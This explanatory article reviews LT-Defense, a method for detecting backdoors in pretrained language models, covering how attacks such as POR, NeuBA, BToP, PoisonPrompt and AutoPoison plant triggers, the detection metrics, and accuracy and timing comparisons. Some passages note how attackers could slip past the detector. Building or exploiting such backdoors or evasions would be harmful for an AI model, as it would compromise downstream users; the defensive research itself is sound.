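# LT-Defense: detecting backdoors in language models without searching for triggers

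## Backdoors in pretrained language models and the cost of searching for them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine learning model and that stays hidden until the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. In a language model, the trigger is usually a word or short phrase. *LT-Defense*, a paper by Xu, Fang and colleagues at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024, introduced a method of the same name for detecting whether a language model contains a backdoor. The method runs a few hundred ordinary sentences through the model and looks for a statistical distortion in the outputs. Most earlier detectors searched for the trigger or its effect inside the model, which is slow on text.

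### A poisoned model from a public hub

Suppose a company wants to sort news articles by topic. Training a language model from scratch costs too much, so its engineers download a pretrained one from a public hub such as Hugging Face and adapt it with a few thousand labelled articles. The finished classifier does well on test articles. But whoever uploaded the model had trained it so that the classifier assigns any article containing the rare string "cf" to one fixed topic.

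In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested almost exactly this case. They planted six triggers ("cf", "mn", "tq" and three more like them) in RoBERTa-large, a widely used pretrained model, and adapted it to AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. The resulting classifier labeled 94.57% of clean articles correctly, compared with 95.00% for one built on an untouched copy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result, was 99.98%. This rate is a little high because Wei and colleagues counted a success whenever any one of the six triggers pushed an article into a wrong category, though a real attacker could also try six triggers.

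Planting the backdoor takes little compute. Wei and colleagues poisoned a RoBERTa-large model in less than 70 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. An attacker can then distribute the model through a public hub. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face and reported it, and the company confirmed that the threat was real.

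The attacker trains for two goals at once. The model must keep working normally on clean text, or nobody will use it, and it must produce the attacker's chosen output on triggered text. Xu, Fang and colleagues write this as one objective:

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\,\mu_1 L_1\big(F_\theta(X),\,Y\big) + \mu_2 L_2\big(F_\theta(\tau(X,T)),\,\hat{Y}\big)\right]$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $X$ is a training text, and $Y$ is its correct output. The function $\tau(X,T)$ inserts the trigger $T$ into the text, and $\hat{Y}$ is the attack target, the output the attacker wants. The normal training loss $L_1$ and the backdoor loss $L_2$ measure how far the model is from the attacker's two goals, staying unnoticed and succeeding often, respectively. The coefficients $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ set the balance between these goals.

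### Two families of attack

An attacker who poisons a pretrained model does not know what it will later be used for, so $\hat{Y}$ cannot be a topic such as "sports". Task-agnostic attacks therefore target the model's internal output. A model like RoBERTa-large turns each text into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a small classification layer on top converts the vector into a label. The attacker chooses one such vector in advance, the predefined vector (PV), and trains the model to output it for every text that contains the trigger. The classification layer then gives every triggered text the same label. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a sentiment classifier rates "I love the book Harry Poter!" as positive. Replacing the title with the trigger "Don Quixote" changes the vector to all ones and the label to negative.

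The label a PV produces depends on the later training, even on its random seed, so attackers usually plant several triggers whose PVs lie far apart. In one of Shen and colleagues' arrangements, eight triggers reached an average of 95% of the AG News categories.

Three task-agnostic attacks matter for LT-Defense, and they differ mainly in how they keep the model useful:

- POR, the attack of Shen and colleagues, keeps a frozen clean copy of the model alongside the one under attack. It trains the poisoned model to match the copy everywhere except at the output position that should turn into the PV.
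- NeuBA, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, adds the backdoor loss to the ordinary pretraining loss. It uses rare tokens (words or word pieces) as triggers, since later training seldom touches them.
- BToP, from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, also combines the two losses but places the PV at the masked position, the blank that models like RoBERTa learn to fill in. It targets users who recast classification as guessing a missing word.

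Fine-tuning updates all the model's weights and gradually removes such a backdoor if there is enough clean data. Prompt-tuning leaves the backdoor in place because it freezes those weights and trains only a small set of added parameters, the prompt. Wei and colleagues used prompt-tuning in the AG News case.

Xu, Fang and colleagues call the other family task-related. These attacks map inputs directly to a chosen token or text, without a PV in between. The researchers built one themselves, a variant of BToP in which the trigger makes the model output one particular next token.

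PoisonPrompt, by Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), hides the backdoor in the tuned prompt and leaves the model's weights clean. The attacker poisons about 5% of the training examples and optimises the prompt and the trigger words together, so that queries containing the trigger return tokens from a chosen list. People trade prompts on online marketplaces, where an attacker could plausibly distribute a poisoned one. More recently, *BAPLe++* (2026) demonstrates backdoors in learned prompts for medical models with frozen encoders.

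Unlike the other attacks, AutoPoison has no trigger. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), Shu, Wang and colleagues poison the question-and-answer examples that teach a model to follow instructions. The attacker has a second language model write the poisoned answers, ordering it, for instance, to mention McDonald's or to explain why it cannot help, and removes that order from the example. By the definition above, this is data poisoning and hardly a backdoor. Xu, Fang and colleagues include it anyway, noting that a detector built to find triggers will mostly miss it.

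The version of AutoPoison tested in LT-Defense is also cruder than the original. It inserts a fixed phrase or substitutes a fixed refusal, much like the hand-made baseline that Shu and colleagues built for comparison. That baseline produced less natural text than AutoPoison did. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well, was 3.90 for clean answers, 4.86 for AutoPoison's brand insertions and 7.38 for the hand-made ones. A phrase repeated word for word should also be easier to detect in a model's output statistics than varied, fluent sentences, so success against this version is only weak evidence of success against the original.

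### Why searching is slow on text

The standard way to detect a backdoor is trigger inversion. The defender keeps the model fixed and optimises over possible triggers until one of them forces the same output on every sentence:

$$\arg\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, L\big(F_\theta(\tau'(X,T)),\,Y^{*}\big)$$

$Y^{*}$ is the output under suspicion, and $\tau'$ is the defender's guess at how the trigger enters the text. If the search finds a working trigger, the defender treats the model as backdoored.

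Searching for triggers is a mature technique for images, where pixel values vary continuously and the search can improve a candidate trigger in small steps. Words are discrete, so a point between the input vectors of two words, such as "cf" and "mn", usually corresponds to no word. PICCOLO, the strongest text method that Wei and colleagues compared against, replaces the choice of a word with a probability distribution over the vocabulary, which can change smoothly. This works on some backdoors, but the search can still fail to converge.

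It fails badly on PVs. Wei and colleagues planted six POR backdoors in each of 12 pretrained models, added an AG News classifier to each, and ran PICCOLO 20 times per model. Of these 240 runs, 8 converged, and none of the 8 found a true trigger. They had found other word strings that happen to fool the classifier. (Wei and colleagues had to remove one of PICCOLO's steps, which assumes a backdoor in the classification layer, so this was not quite the method as its designers intended it.)

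Search time also grows with the number of possible targets, because the defender does not know $Y^{*}$ and has to search once for each possibility. A sentiment classifier has two classes, so it needs two searches. A model that predicts the next token chooses from a whole vocabulary, which has 50,265 tokens in the example that Xu, Fang and colleagues give. If one search took a minute, the classifier would take two minutes and the token predictor about 35 days. Faster search methods shorten each search but do not reduce the number of searches, which is even larger if the attack target is a phrase.

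### LMSanitator: searching for the vector instead

LMSanitator, which Wei and colleagues presented at NDSS 2024, avoids much of this trouble for task-agnostic backdoors by searching for predefined attack vectors (PVs) instead of triggers. It relies on the fact that inserting a trigger moves a sentence's output vector a long way, while an ordinary word barely moves it, and that different sentences with the same trigger end up at nearly the same point.

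The first step, PV mining, turns these regularities into a search:

1. Make two frozen copies of the suspect model and feed both the same clean sentences.
2. In one copy, insert a few trainable vectors (seven by default) at a random place among the input vectors. They need not correspond to real words, so the search can move them smoothly.
3. Adjust the inserted vectors so that the two copies' outputs move apart, while the outputs for different sentences in the altered copy become alike.
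4. If the search converges, record the output as a candidate PV. Then restart from new initial values, with a penalty for coming back to a vector already on the list.

The restarts are necessary because most attempts find nothing. With a single PV planted in RoBERTa-large, a basic version of the search converged about once in 20 tries. Wei and colleagues therefore ran 30 rounds per model to detect a backdoor, and up to 1,000 to find as many of its PVs as possible.

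PV filtering then removes false candidates, such as those that arise only because the inserted vectors took values no real word has. If any candidate remains, the method labels the model backdoored. A user who wants to keep the model anyway can add PV monitoring, which compares each new output with the PVs on the list. If the signs match in about 80% or more of positions, the monitor treats the input as triggered and deletes words until the output no longer matches.

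In Wei and colleagues' tests, LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of them clean and half backdoored. Accuracy ranged from 98.0% on BERT-base-cased down to 85.4% on RoBERTa-large, where it missed 11 of 30 NeuBA backdoors. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the search converging less easily in larger models. LMSanitator makes the search much more tractable but still has to search, and it cannot detect attacks that use no PV, such as PoisonPrompt and AutoPoison, because they give it nothing to search for.

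### What LT-Defense assumes, and whether it was first

LT-Defense does not search for triggers. It computes the Head-Feature Rate (HFR) to detect task-agnostic backdoors and the Abnormal Token Score (ATS) to detect task-related ones, and compares each with the values for benign models.

To use LT-Defense, the defender needs the model's numerical outputs: the output vector for HFR and the scores over the whole vocabulary for ATS. A chat service that returns only finished text would not be enough. The defender also needs 500 clean sentences for the task-agnostic tests and 50 for the task-related ones, but does not need to know the trigger, the attack or the training data.

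The remaining requirement is the most demanding, because the defender must already have a trustworthy model of the same architecture. Xu, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned five benign reference models per architecture to set the HFR thresholds, and ATS also needs a benign model for comparison. A defender who has such a model would probably still want the suspect one because it offers something extra, such as further training on legal or biomedical text. Shen and colleagues name this kind of specialised model as good bait. LMSanitator has a comparable requirement, since Wei and colleagues set its thresholds using five models per architecture that they had deliberately backdoored.

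Xu, Fang and colleagues' description of LT-Defense as "the first searching-free backdoor defense" is too broad. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, had already judged models without inverting a trigger, and the LT-Defense paper cites their work. They trained 2,048 benign and 2,048 backdoored small models on the same task as the suspect model, then trained a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart from their outputs on 10 queries. Optimising those queries is a kind of search, but the defender does it once, during training, and checking a new model for the same task takes only the 10 queries.

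Xu, Wang and colleagues tested their method on one text task, classifying film reviews with a trigger of one or two words, and it reached an AUC of 89.23%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 50% is chance. The averages on images, speech and tabular data were higher. The main obstacle for language models is the need to train thousands of them, which is practical for small review classifiers but not for models the size of RoBERTa-large. Fewer may be enough, since 128 backdoored and 128 benign models gave good results on two image tasks, but the experiments did not include pretrained language models or text generation. A narrower claim for LT-Defense is therefore easier to defend, namely that it checks pretrained and text-generating models without running a search for each suspect model or learning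 from a large collection of purpose-built backdoored models.

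## How clean sentences reveal a backdoor

An attacker trains a poisoned model to behave normally until the trigger appears, so sentences without the trigger should give nothing away. Xu, Fang and colleagues argue that they do, because planting a backdoor resembles training on unbalanced data. Their argument has four premises:

1. Poisoning adds many training examples that share the attack target.
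2. Training on unbalanced data enlarges the region of outputs belonging to the over-represented class.
3. The outputs for clean sentences therefore drift towards the attack target.
4. This drift is larger than the normal variation between benign models.

The support for this chain is experimental. In the NeurIPS paper checklist, Xu, Fang and colleagues write that their paper "does not include theoretical results".

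### Unbalanced data and oversized classes

Poisoning adds examples of the attack target to the training data, often many of them. In the LT-Defense experiments, the POR attack used 3,000 sentences for each trigger and paired them all with one predefined vector (PV), whereas each clean sentence has its own output. For NeuBA, Zhang and colleagues make a poisoned copy of every clean training sentence. PoisonPrompt fits the premise less well. About 95% of its training examples stay clean and lead to a few label words, such as "worst" and "delightful", so the attack target is probably not the over-represented output.

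A classifier trained on imbalanced data is also known to favor the common classes, which is called the long-tailed effect. If a model learns from 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, it will do best on average by guessing "cat" when shown a blurred animal, so the boundary between the classes shifts and some dogs are classified as cats. *Long-Tailed Visual Recognition via Permutation-Invariant Head-to-Tail* (2025) is an attempt to correct this effect in image models by transferring information from the common classes to the rare ones.

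This reasoning is hard to apply to backdoors. A PV is a point in a continuous space, not a class, so it has no boundary to move until someone adds a classification layer. The cat example also depends on the photograph being blurred, because a model favours the common class when the input is ambiguous. A rare string like "cf" has little ambiguity. In principle, a model could therefore tie the target to the trigger alone and treat every other sentence exactly as before. Zhang and colleagues expect something close to this, since large pretrained models have enough spare capacity to learn both the backdoor and good representations.

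In practice, models do not seem to learn the trigger quite so precisely. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that backdoor training of image classifiers inevitably leaves other inputs that activate the same backdoor. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found unintended triggers in several poisoned language models using *Patronus*, a search-based method for detecting task-agnostic backdoors. They suspect that training with several triggers at once produces them. These results suggest that the region leading to the target is larger than the attacker intended, but finding the extra inputs took a search, so the results do not show that ordinary sentences fall into that region or move towards it.

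### Do clean outputs drift towards the target?

The main objection to relying on the drift is that the attacker already trains against it. The normal loss penalises changes on clean text, and POR does so most directly, by training the model's outputs to match those of a frozen clean copy. Shen and colleagues explain that without this step the output for a benign text "will also turn into" the attacker's vector. This confirms that clean sentences do drift, but also shows that a competent attacker knows about the drift and counteracts most of it.

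NeuBA and BToP allow clean vectors to drift more, because the ordinary pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts words. Many different output vectors can produce the same predictions, so clean vectors can move some way before the loss rises much.

Zhao and colleagues compared BERT's outputs for clean and triggered sentences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Pairs of clean sentences had an average similarity of 0.638 in the clean model and 0.688 in the backdoored one. Clean outputs were therefore slightly more alike in the backdoored model, as Xu, Fang and colleagues would predict. But the similarity between clean and triggered sentences in the backdoored model was only 0.084. In another BERT, poisoned with POR, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.17 across six triggers.

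So the clean sentences had moved closer to each other while staying nearly at right angles to the triggered ones. They may also have drifted slightly towards the target, but the figures don't show how close they were to the PV before poisoning, so we can't tell. Still, the diagram in the LT-Defense paper, which shows benign outputs moving visibly towards the attacker's vector, exaggerates what happens in this model.

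A further difficulty comes from the PVs themselves. Xu, Chen and colleagues built the six target vectors for BToP from these patterns, repeating each one 256 times to fill RoBERTa-large's 1,024 output features:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(-1,-1,1,1),\quad (-1,1,-1,1),\quad (-1,1,1,-1),\\
&(1,-1,-1,1),\quad (1,-1,1,-1),\quad (1,1,-1,-1)
\end{aligned}$$

In every position, three of the six vectors have +1 and three have −1. The LT-Defense experiments use six PVs of the same kind. If all six triggers pull on clean sentences equally, their pulls cancel in every feature. A general drift "towards the targets" then predicts no particular change in the signs of the output features, and LT-Defense measures those signs. Clean sentences might still drift towards one PV more than the others, or poisoning might compress them into a smaller region to keep them apart from the triggered ones. The second possibility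 would fit Zhao and colleagues' figures, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Counting head features

To detect task-agnostic backdoors, the defender runs $N$ clean sentences through the model and records, for each output feature, how often its value is positive:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{X} \mathbf{1}\left[F_\theta(X)_i > 0\right]$$

$F_\theta(X)_i$ is the value of feature $i$ for sentence $X$, and the bracket counts 1 if that value is above zero and 0 otherwise. Xu, Fang and colleagues call the feature a head feature if $p_i$ lies outside the interval from $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ to $\lambda_2 = 0.98$. In other words, its sign is almost the same whatever the sentence. The Head-Feature Rate is the share of such features among all $K$ output features:

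$$\mathrm{HFR} = \frac{\text{number of head features}}{K}$$

With 500 sentences, a feature counts toward the HFR if it is positive on fewer than 10 of them or more than 490. Xu, Fang and colleagues compare two RoBERTa-large models. The benign one has an HFR of 0.429 (about 439 of its 1,024 features), and the one poisoned with BToP has an HFR of 0.807 (about 826 features). The accepted range for this architecture is 0.3 to 0.5, so LT-Defense passes the first model and flags the second.

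Even in a model with no backdoor, more than two fifths of the features hardly ever change sign, so a head feature is not suspicious in itself. Detection depends on comparing the model's total number of head features with the totals of other models.

HFR also uses only the signs of the values. If a feature's values followed a normal distribution across sentences, it would count as a head feature once its mean was about two standard deviations from zero. Poisoning can therefore raise HFR by moving the mean away from zero, as the long-tail argument supposes, or by reducing the spread, which requires no movement towards the target. The opposite changes lower it. A high HFR is evidence that clean outputs have become more uniform, but the defender cannot tell from it which change was responsible.

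One result does link HFR to the amount of poisoning. When Xu, Fang and colleagues increased the number of triggers from one to six, the distortion under BToP became more obvious. They attribute this to their version of BToP, which poisons a larger share of the data as triggers are added. The result fits the first premise, but it is hard to explain as a simple pull towards the PVs, which should be strongest with one trigger and partly cancel with six.

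### Ranking tokens

Task-related attacks aim at a token or a phrase, so the defender looks at the model's scores over its vocabulary. For each token, LT-Defense averages the score over all test sentences and then ranks the tokens by this average, with rank 1 for the highest:

$$\mathrm{ID}(t) = \text{rank of } t \text{ by } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{X} \mathrm{Logits}(F_\theta, X)_t$$

In a benign model this average rank roughly follows how common the token is in the test data, so "The" and "a" come near the top. The Abnormal Token Score compares the token's rank in the tested model with its rank in a benign one and divides by the size of the vocabulary, $|V|$:

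$$\mathrm{ATS}(t) = \frac{\left|\mathrm{ID}_{\text{benign}}(t) - \mathrm{ID}_{\text{test}}(t)\right|}{|V|}$$

The defender computes this score only for the highest-ranked tokens and flags the model if any of their scores exceeds a threshold. This limit is sensible because thousands of tokens far down the list have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change can move one of them many places.

The worked example in the paper uses OPT-1.3b, a text-generating model, after an AutoPoison attack that makes it add a web address to its answers. The test inputs are ordinary questions, such as when Virgin Australia started operating. In the benign model "http" has rank 9,600, and in the poisoned one it has rank 2, just below "The". The score is

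$$\mathrm{ATS}(\text{http}) = \frac{9{,}600 - 2}{50{,}265} \approx 0.1909$$

The threshold is 0.001, or about 50 ranks in this vocabulary, for what Xu, Fang and colleagues call token prediction. It is 0.01, or about 503 ranks, for token flipping, where the attack replaces one answer token with another. The jump of 9,598 ranks far exceeds both thresholds.

The high rank of "http" on clean inputs is striking, but it is a poor test of the long-tail argument. AutoPoison works without a trigger, so the high rank is an intended effect of the attack rather than a side effect. The next-token version of BToP is more informative because its target is supposed to stay hidden until the trigger appears. LT-Defense detects those models as well, which suggests that the backdoor does affect clean outputs somewhat.

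The threshold of 50 ranks is also strict enough to flag harmless changes. If a company trained a model on court judgments, "plaintiff" might rise from rank 3,000 to rank 60. Its ATS would be about 0.058, well over either threshold, though nobody had attacked the model. Xu, Fang and colleagues encounter a similar problem with PoisonPrompt. The sentiment task uses a few words as its labels, so even a benign model favours those words and their synonyms. Ordinary training can therefore produce a long-tailed effect that ATS alone cannot distinguish from one caused by an attacker.

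### Where the normal range comes from

Both metrics depend on what the defender accepts as normal. The HFR limits for each architecture come from five benign reference models, but Xu, Fang and colleagues give no formula for turning their values into a range, and the published limits are round numbers.

The ranges differ widely between architectures. BERT-base-cased has a range of 0.2 to 0.4 and its larger version 0.4 to 0.6, so the two overlap only at 0.4. ALBERT-large has a range of 0.3 to 0.4, and both OPT models have 0 to 0.2. A defender therefore cannot use the limits of a similar model. A clean OPT model would look badly distorted if it were judged by RoBERTa's range.

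Five reference models are also a small sample of the ways harmless training can change a model. Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs enough to make defences based on previously computed output patterns unreliable. Xu, Chen and colleagues saw a drastic shift of this kind in the vector that a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large uses for classification. The criticism in *Patronus* is aimed mainly at LMSanitator, whose stored PVs may no longer match after fine-tuning, but it also applies to HFR limits. If a suspect model was trained differently from the five reference models, its HFR may lie outside their range even if it has no backdoor.

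ATS needs less preparation, since its thresholds are the same for every architecture. But its benign model should share the suspect model's vocabulary and preferably have had similar training. If that model has the same backdoor, the target will rank high in both and the difference will disappear.

If a defender has no trusted copy of a model but the model is derived from a well-known release, the original release is a reasonable substitute. The defender can fine-tune it several times to get the HFR limits, but must then trust the original developer. If the model is a new architecture that exists only as one download from an unknown source, the defender has nothing to compare either metric with. The defender could still inspect the highest-ranked tokens by eye, and "http" in second place would look odd to most people, but nobody can tell from first principles whether an HFR of 0.4 is healthy.

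### Eleven models from Hugging Face

Xu, Fang and colleagues also computed HFR for eleven models downloaded from Hugging Face. Three were poisoned. The NeuBA team published two of them, and the third appears to be Shen and colleagues' own upload. LT-Defense classified all eleven models correctly.

| Model | Status | HFR | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-uncased | clean | 0.371 | none listed |
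| Legal BERT (base, uncased) | clean | 0.249 | none listed |
| NeuBA BERT | poisoned | 0.075 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Backdoored BERT (POR) | poisoned | 0.419 | 0.2–0.4 |
| NeuBA RoBERTa-base | poisoned | 0.276 | 0.3–0.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | clean | 0.322 | 0.3–0.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | clean | 0.347 | 0.3–0.5 |
| ALBERT-base | clean | 0.195 | 0.15–0.3 |
| ALBERT-large | clean | 0.357 | 0.3–0.4 |
| OPT-125m | clean | 0.052 | 0–0.2 |
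| OPT-350m | clean | 0.036 | 0–0.2 |

Two of the three detections were close enough that slightly different limits would have changed them. The POR model exceeds its ceiling of 0.4 by 0.019, or about 15 of the 768 features in a model of this size. The NeuBA RoBERTa is below its floor of 0.3 by 0.024, or about 18 features. The clean RoBERTa-base is only 0.022 above the same floor, so a slightly higher floor would have flagged it too.

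The third detection is clear, although it is uncertain which range the model should be compared with. The LT-Defense paper lists the NeuBA BERT as cased, but Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as uncased, and there is no published range for BERT-base-uncased. Still, the model's value of 0.075 is also far below those of both clean uncased models.

Those two clean models show how much HFR can vary without any attack. Legal BERT, trained on legal text, scores 0.122 lower than the general BERT-base-uncased, while the poisoned and clean RoBERTa-base models differ by only 0.046. The premise that backdoor drift exceeds normal variation holds easily for the BToP example, where poisoning nearly doubled the HFR, but not for every attack.

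The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because seven of the eight clean models are original releases from large developers and are closely related to the models used to set the limits. Legal BERT is the only specialised model of the eight, the kind of download a defender would most want to check, and its architecture has no listed range.

Both public NeuBA models have an HFR below the benign range, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the long-tail argument. If poisoning pulls clean sentences towards the target and so fixes the signs of more features, HFR should rise, as it did for the POR model and in the BToP example. LT-Defense detected the NeuBA models only because it has a lower threshold as well as an upper one. Opposing pulls from several PVs might bring some features closer to zero and make their signs less stable, but the BToP example also used balanced PVs,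 and its HFR rose sharply.

HFR therefore works as a two-sided anomaly test. It detects that a model's clean outputs differ in either direction from those of a few related benign models, whatever the reason. This is useful to a defender, but weaker than detecting a pull towards an attacker's target. For the OPT models the test is one-sided, because their accepted range starts at 0, the lowest possible HFR. It would miss a NeuBA-style attack that reduced the number of head features in an OPT model.

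## Detection accuracy and computing time

Besides a side test on the eleven Hugging Face models, Xu, Fang and colleagues ran their main experiment on 1,440 models of their own, with 30 benign and 30 poisoned models for each combination of eight architectures and three task-agnostic attacks (POR, BToP and NeuBA). Each poisoned model contained six triggers. LT-Defense wrongly flagged 13 of the 720 benign models and missed 14 of the 720 poisoned ones, an accuracy of 98.1%.

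### Errors on task-agnostic backdoors

For six of the architectures, Xu, Fang and colleagues also ran LMSanitator, which searches for the attacker's output vectors. The table below totals the errors across the three attacks, so each row covers 90 benign and 90 poisoned models. Times are averages per model.

| Architecture | LT-Defense: false alarms / misses | LMSanitator: false alarms / misses | LT-Defense: time | LMSanitator: time |
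|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0 / 1 | 11 / 0 | 0.9 s | 181 s |
| RoBERTa-large | 8 / 7 | 8 / 12 | 2.5 s | 359 s |
| BERT-base-cased | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.9 s | 341 s |
| BERT-large-cased | 0 / 0 | 8 / 4 | 2.5 s | 545 s |
| ALBERT-base | 1 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 1.1 s | 253 s |
| ALBERT-large | 2 / 3 | 7 / 7 | 3.3 s | 562 s |
| OPT-125m | 1 / 1 | not run | 2.5 s | not run |
| OPT-350m | 0 / 0 | not run | 3.3 s | not run |

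Where both methods were tested, LT-Defense made 25 errors in 1,080 checks (97.7% accuracy) and LMSanitator made 65 (94.0%). The gap is 3.7 percentage points, although Xu, Fang and colleagues give it as 2.8 in their text. LT-Defense made fewer errors in 14 of the 18 combinations of architecture and attack and tied in three. LMSanitator did better only on RoBERTa-large with BToP, where it made two errors and LT-Defense made three.

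LMSanitator seems to have performed normally in this comparison, although Xu, Fang and colleagues used its published settings without retuning it for their own models, which could have put it at a disadvantage. Its detection accuracy was 94.0%, slightly higher than the 92.8% that Wei and colleagues reported. It missed 10 of the 30 RoBERTa-large models poisoned with NeuBA, compared with 11 of 30 in their tests.

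That combination was also the worst for LT-Defense, which missed 6 of the 30. RoBERTa-large accounts for 15 of its 27 errors. Of its 14 misses, 11 were models poisoned with NeuBA and three were models poisoned with BToP. LT-Defense detected all 240 models poisoned with POR, which is odd if the long-tail argument is right. POR does the most to keep clean outputs unchanged, so it should leave the least drift to detect. Either enough drift remains after that correction, or the Head-Feature Rate (HFR) responds to some other side effect of POR's training.

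LT-Defense flagged 59 of the 60 OPT models backdoored with NeuBA. This settles a doubt about whether it would miss them, which arose because it can flag OPT models only when their HFR is too high. NeuBA must therefore have raised HFR above 0.2 in those 59 models, although it lowered HFR in the public BERT and RoBERTa models. This helps detection but makes it harder to say how NeuBA affects clean outputs in general.

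Each group has only 30 models, so if LT-Defense missed 5% of some kind of backdoored model, it would still catch all 30 about one time in five. The totals are more reliable than the individual perfect scores, but they depend on how similar the tested models are to those a defender would meet. Xu, Fang and colleagues describe in detail how they trained the poisoned models but not how they made the 720 benign ones. If they fine-tuned the benign models in the same way as the five reference models that set the HFR limits, the measured false-alarm rate will be lower than it would be on models trained by other people.

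Even a false positive rate of 1.8% matters when backdoors are rare. If one in every 1,000 models on a public hub were backdoored, a defender who checked 1,000 of them would probably catch the backdoored one, but would also flag about 18 clean ones.

### Computing time

On a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, LT-Defense took between 0.8 and 3.4 seconds per model. LMSanitator took between 178 and 603 seconds. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the times were 1.9 and 374 seconds, so LT-Defense was about 200 times faster.

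LT-Defense is faster than LMSanitator because it passes 500 sentences through the model once, in 16 batches at a batch size of 32, and then counts signs. LMSanitator optimises its inserted vectors over many steps and restarts the whole search many times.

Six minutes is a short wait for someone checking one download, but the difference in speed matters more to a hub that wants to check every upload. At these speeds, checking 1,000 models would take more than four days with LMSanitator and about half an hour with LT-Defense. A hub could also run LT-Defense on every model, then LMSanitator only on the flagged ones. In the example above, that would mean 19 searches, or roughly two hours, but any backdoor that LT-Defense missed would go undetected.

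These times leave out preparation. Fine-tuning the five benign reference models for a new architecture could easily take hours, and so could making the five backdoored models that LMSanitator needs for its settings. Both methods require similar preparation, and only once per architecture, so it does not change the comparison much for a defender with many models to check. For a single model of an unfamiliar architecture, preparation would take far longer than running either method.

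Searching has also become faster since then. Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus, their own search-based method, on 436 backdoored models and detected all but one. That test included no clean models, so it did not measure false alarms. In a separate test of how many planted triggers the methods could recover, a quick version of Patronus with two rounds of searching took 0.7 to 2 hours for 30 models, or roughly 90 to 240 seconds per model. This is still far slower than LT-Defense, but Patronus finds the triggers themselves, which a defender can block or train out of the model. Zhao and colleagues did not include LT-Defense in their comparison.

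### Errors on task-related backdoors

For attacks that target a token or phrase, Xu, Fang and colleagues ran another 1,200 checks using the Abnormal Token Score (ATS), half on benign models and half on poisoned ones. LT-Defense made no errors in the 360 checks involving the next-token version of BToP or the 480 involving AutoPoison. With PoisonPrompt, it detected all 180 poisoned models but also flagged 21 of the 180 benign ones, about one in nine.

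The false alarms occur because training on a classification task makes even a benign model rank the label words and their synonyms highly. Xu, Fang and colleagues suggest filtering the results with the label words, but did not measure how much this would help.

If the filter ignored the label words, an attacker could choose one of them as the target, and a backdoor that turned every review into "worst" would go unnoticed. Raising the threshold might work better, since LT-Defense missed no PoisonPrompt models at the current one. But the published results cover only one threshold, so it is unknown how many backdoored models LT-Defense would miss at a higher one.

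The perfect score in 480 checks on AutoPoison is little evidence that LT-Defense can detect hidden backdoors. AutoPoison has no trigger, so its effect shows on ordinary inputs, and a defender could probably find it by reading a few dozen answers. LT-Defense automates that reading, which is useful.

BToP is the better test, because it does have a trigger. But the one target that Xu, Fang and colleagues list for it is "valuation", a word that seldom comes next in ordinary text and so has a long way to rise. A common target would be harder to detect. If a token went from rank 20 in the benign model to rank 1 in the poisoned one, its ATS would be

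$$\frac{20-1}{50{,}265} \approx 0.0004$$

which is below the threshold of 0.001. An attacker who wanted the model to say "not" or "yes" might therefore escape ATS without trying to.

The caption for the timing column in these tests gives the unit as minutes, but the entries are in seconds. Seconds must be right, because RoBERTa-large needed 2.5 seconds for 500 sentences in the task-agnostic test. At that rate, 50 sentences should take about 0.25 seconds, and the entries for BToP on that model are 0.23 and 0.25. The slowest check, of OPT-1.3b with AutoPoison, took 27.3 seconds.

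Xu, Fang and colleagues ran no competing method on these attacks, arguing that a search over 50,265 tokens takes too much computation. A 2025 method called BAIT has since weakened that argument. As Hasan and Hossain (2026) describe it in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the attacker's phrase and follows the most probable continuations across ordinary prompts. Because it doesn't search for the trigger, each attempt takes much less computation. On 153 language models it reached an average AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. Nobody seems to have run BAIT and LT-Defense on the same models.

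### How many clean sentences the method needs

The difference in HFR between benign and poisoned RoBERTa models appeared with few sentences and stabilized after about 500. ATS stabilized sooner, after 30 to 60 sentences. Both trends held when Xu, Fang and colleagues changed the test text. For HFR, they compared WikiText, plain encyclopedia prose, with RTE, a labelled set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference.

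HFR needs more text than ATS because it depends on rare events. For example, a feature that is positive on 3% of all text is just above the 2% limit for a head feature. In a sample of 50 sentences, it has a 22% chance of never being positive, and LT-Defense would then count it by mistake. With 500 sentences, the chance of a mistake falls to about 7%. ATS averages a score over the sentences and ignores small changes in rank (up to about 50 places in a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens), so small fluctuations affect it less.

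The choice of trigger words also made little difference. When Xu, Fang and colleagues replaced "cf" and the others with randomly generated triggers such as "forebowels" and "amellus", benign and poisoned RoBERTa-base models remained clearly separated. All of these triggers are rare words, and the experiments did not include a trigger made of a natural sentence or a grammatical pattern.

### Attackers who know about LT-Defense

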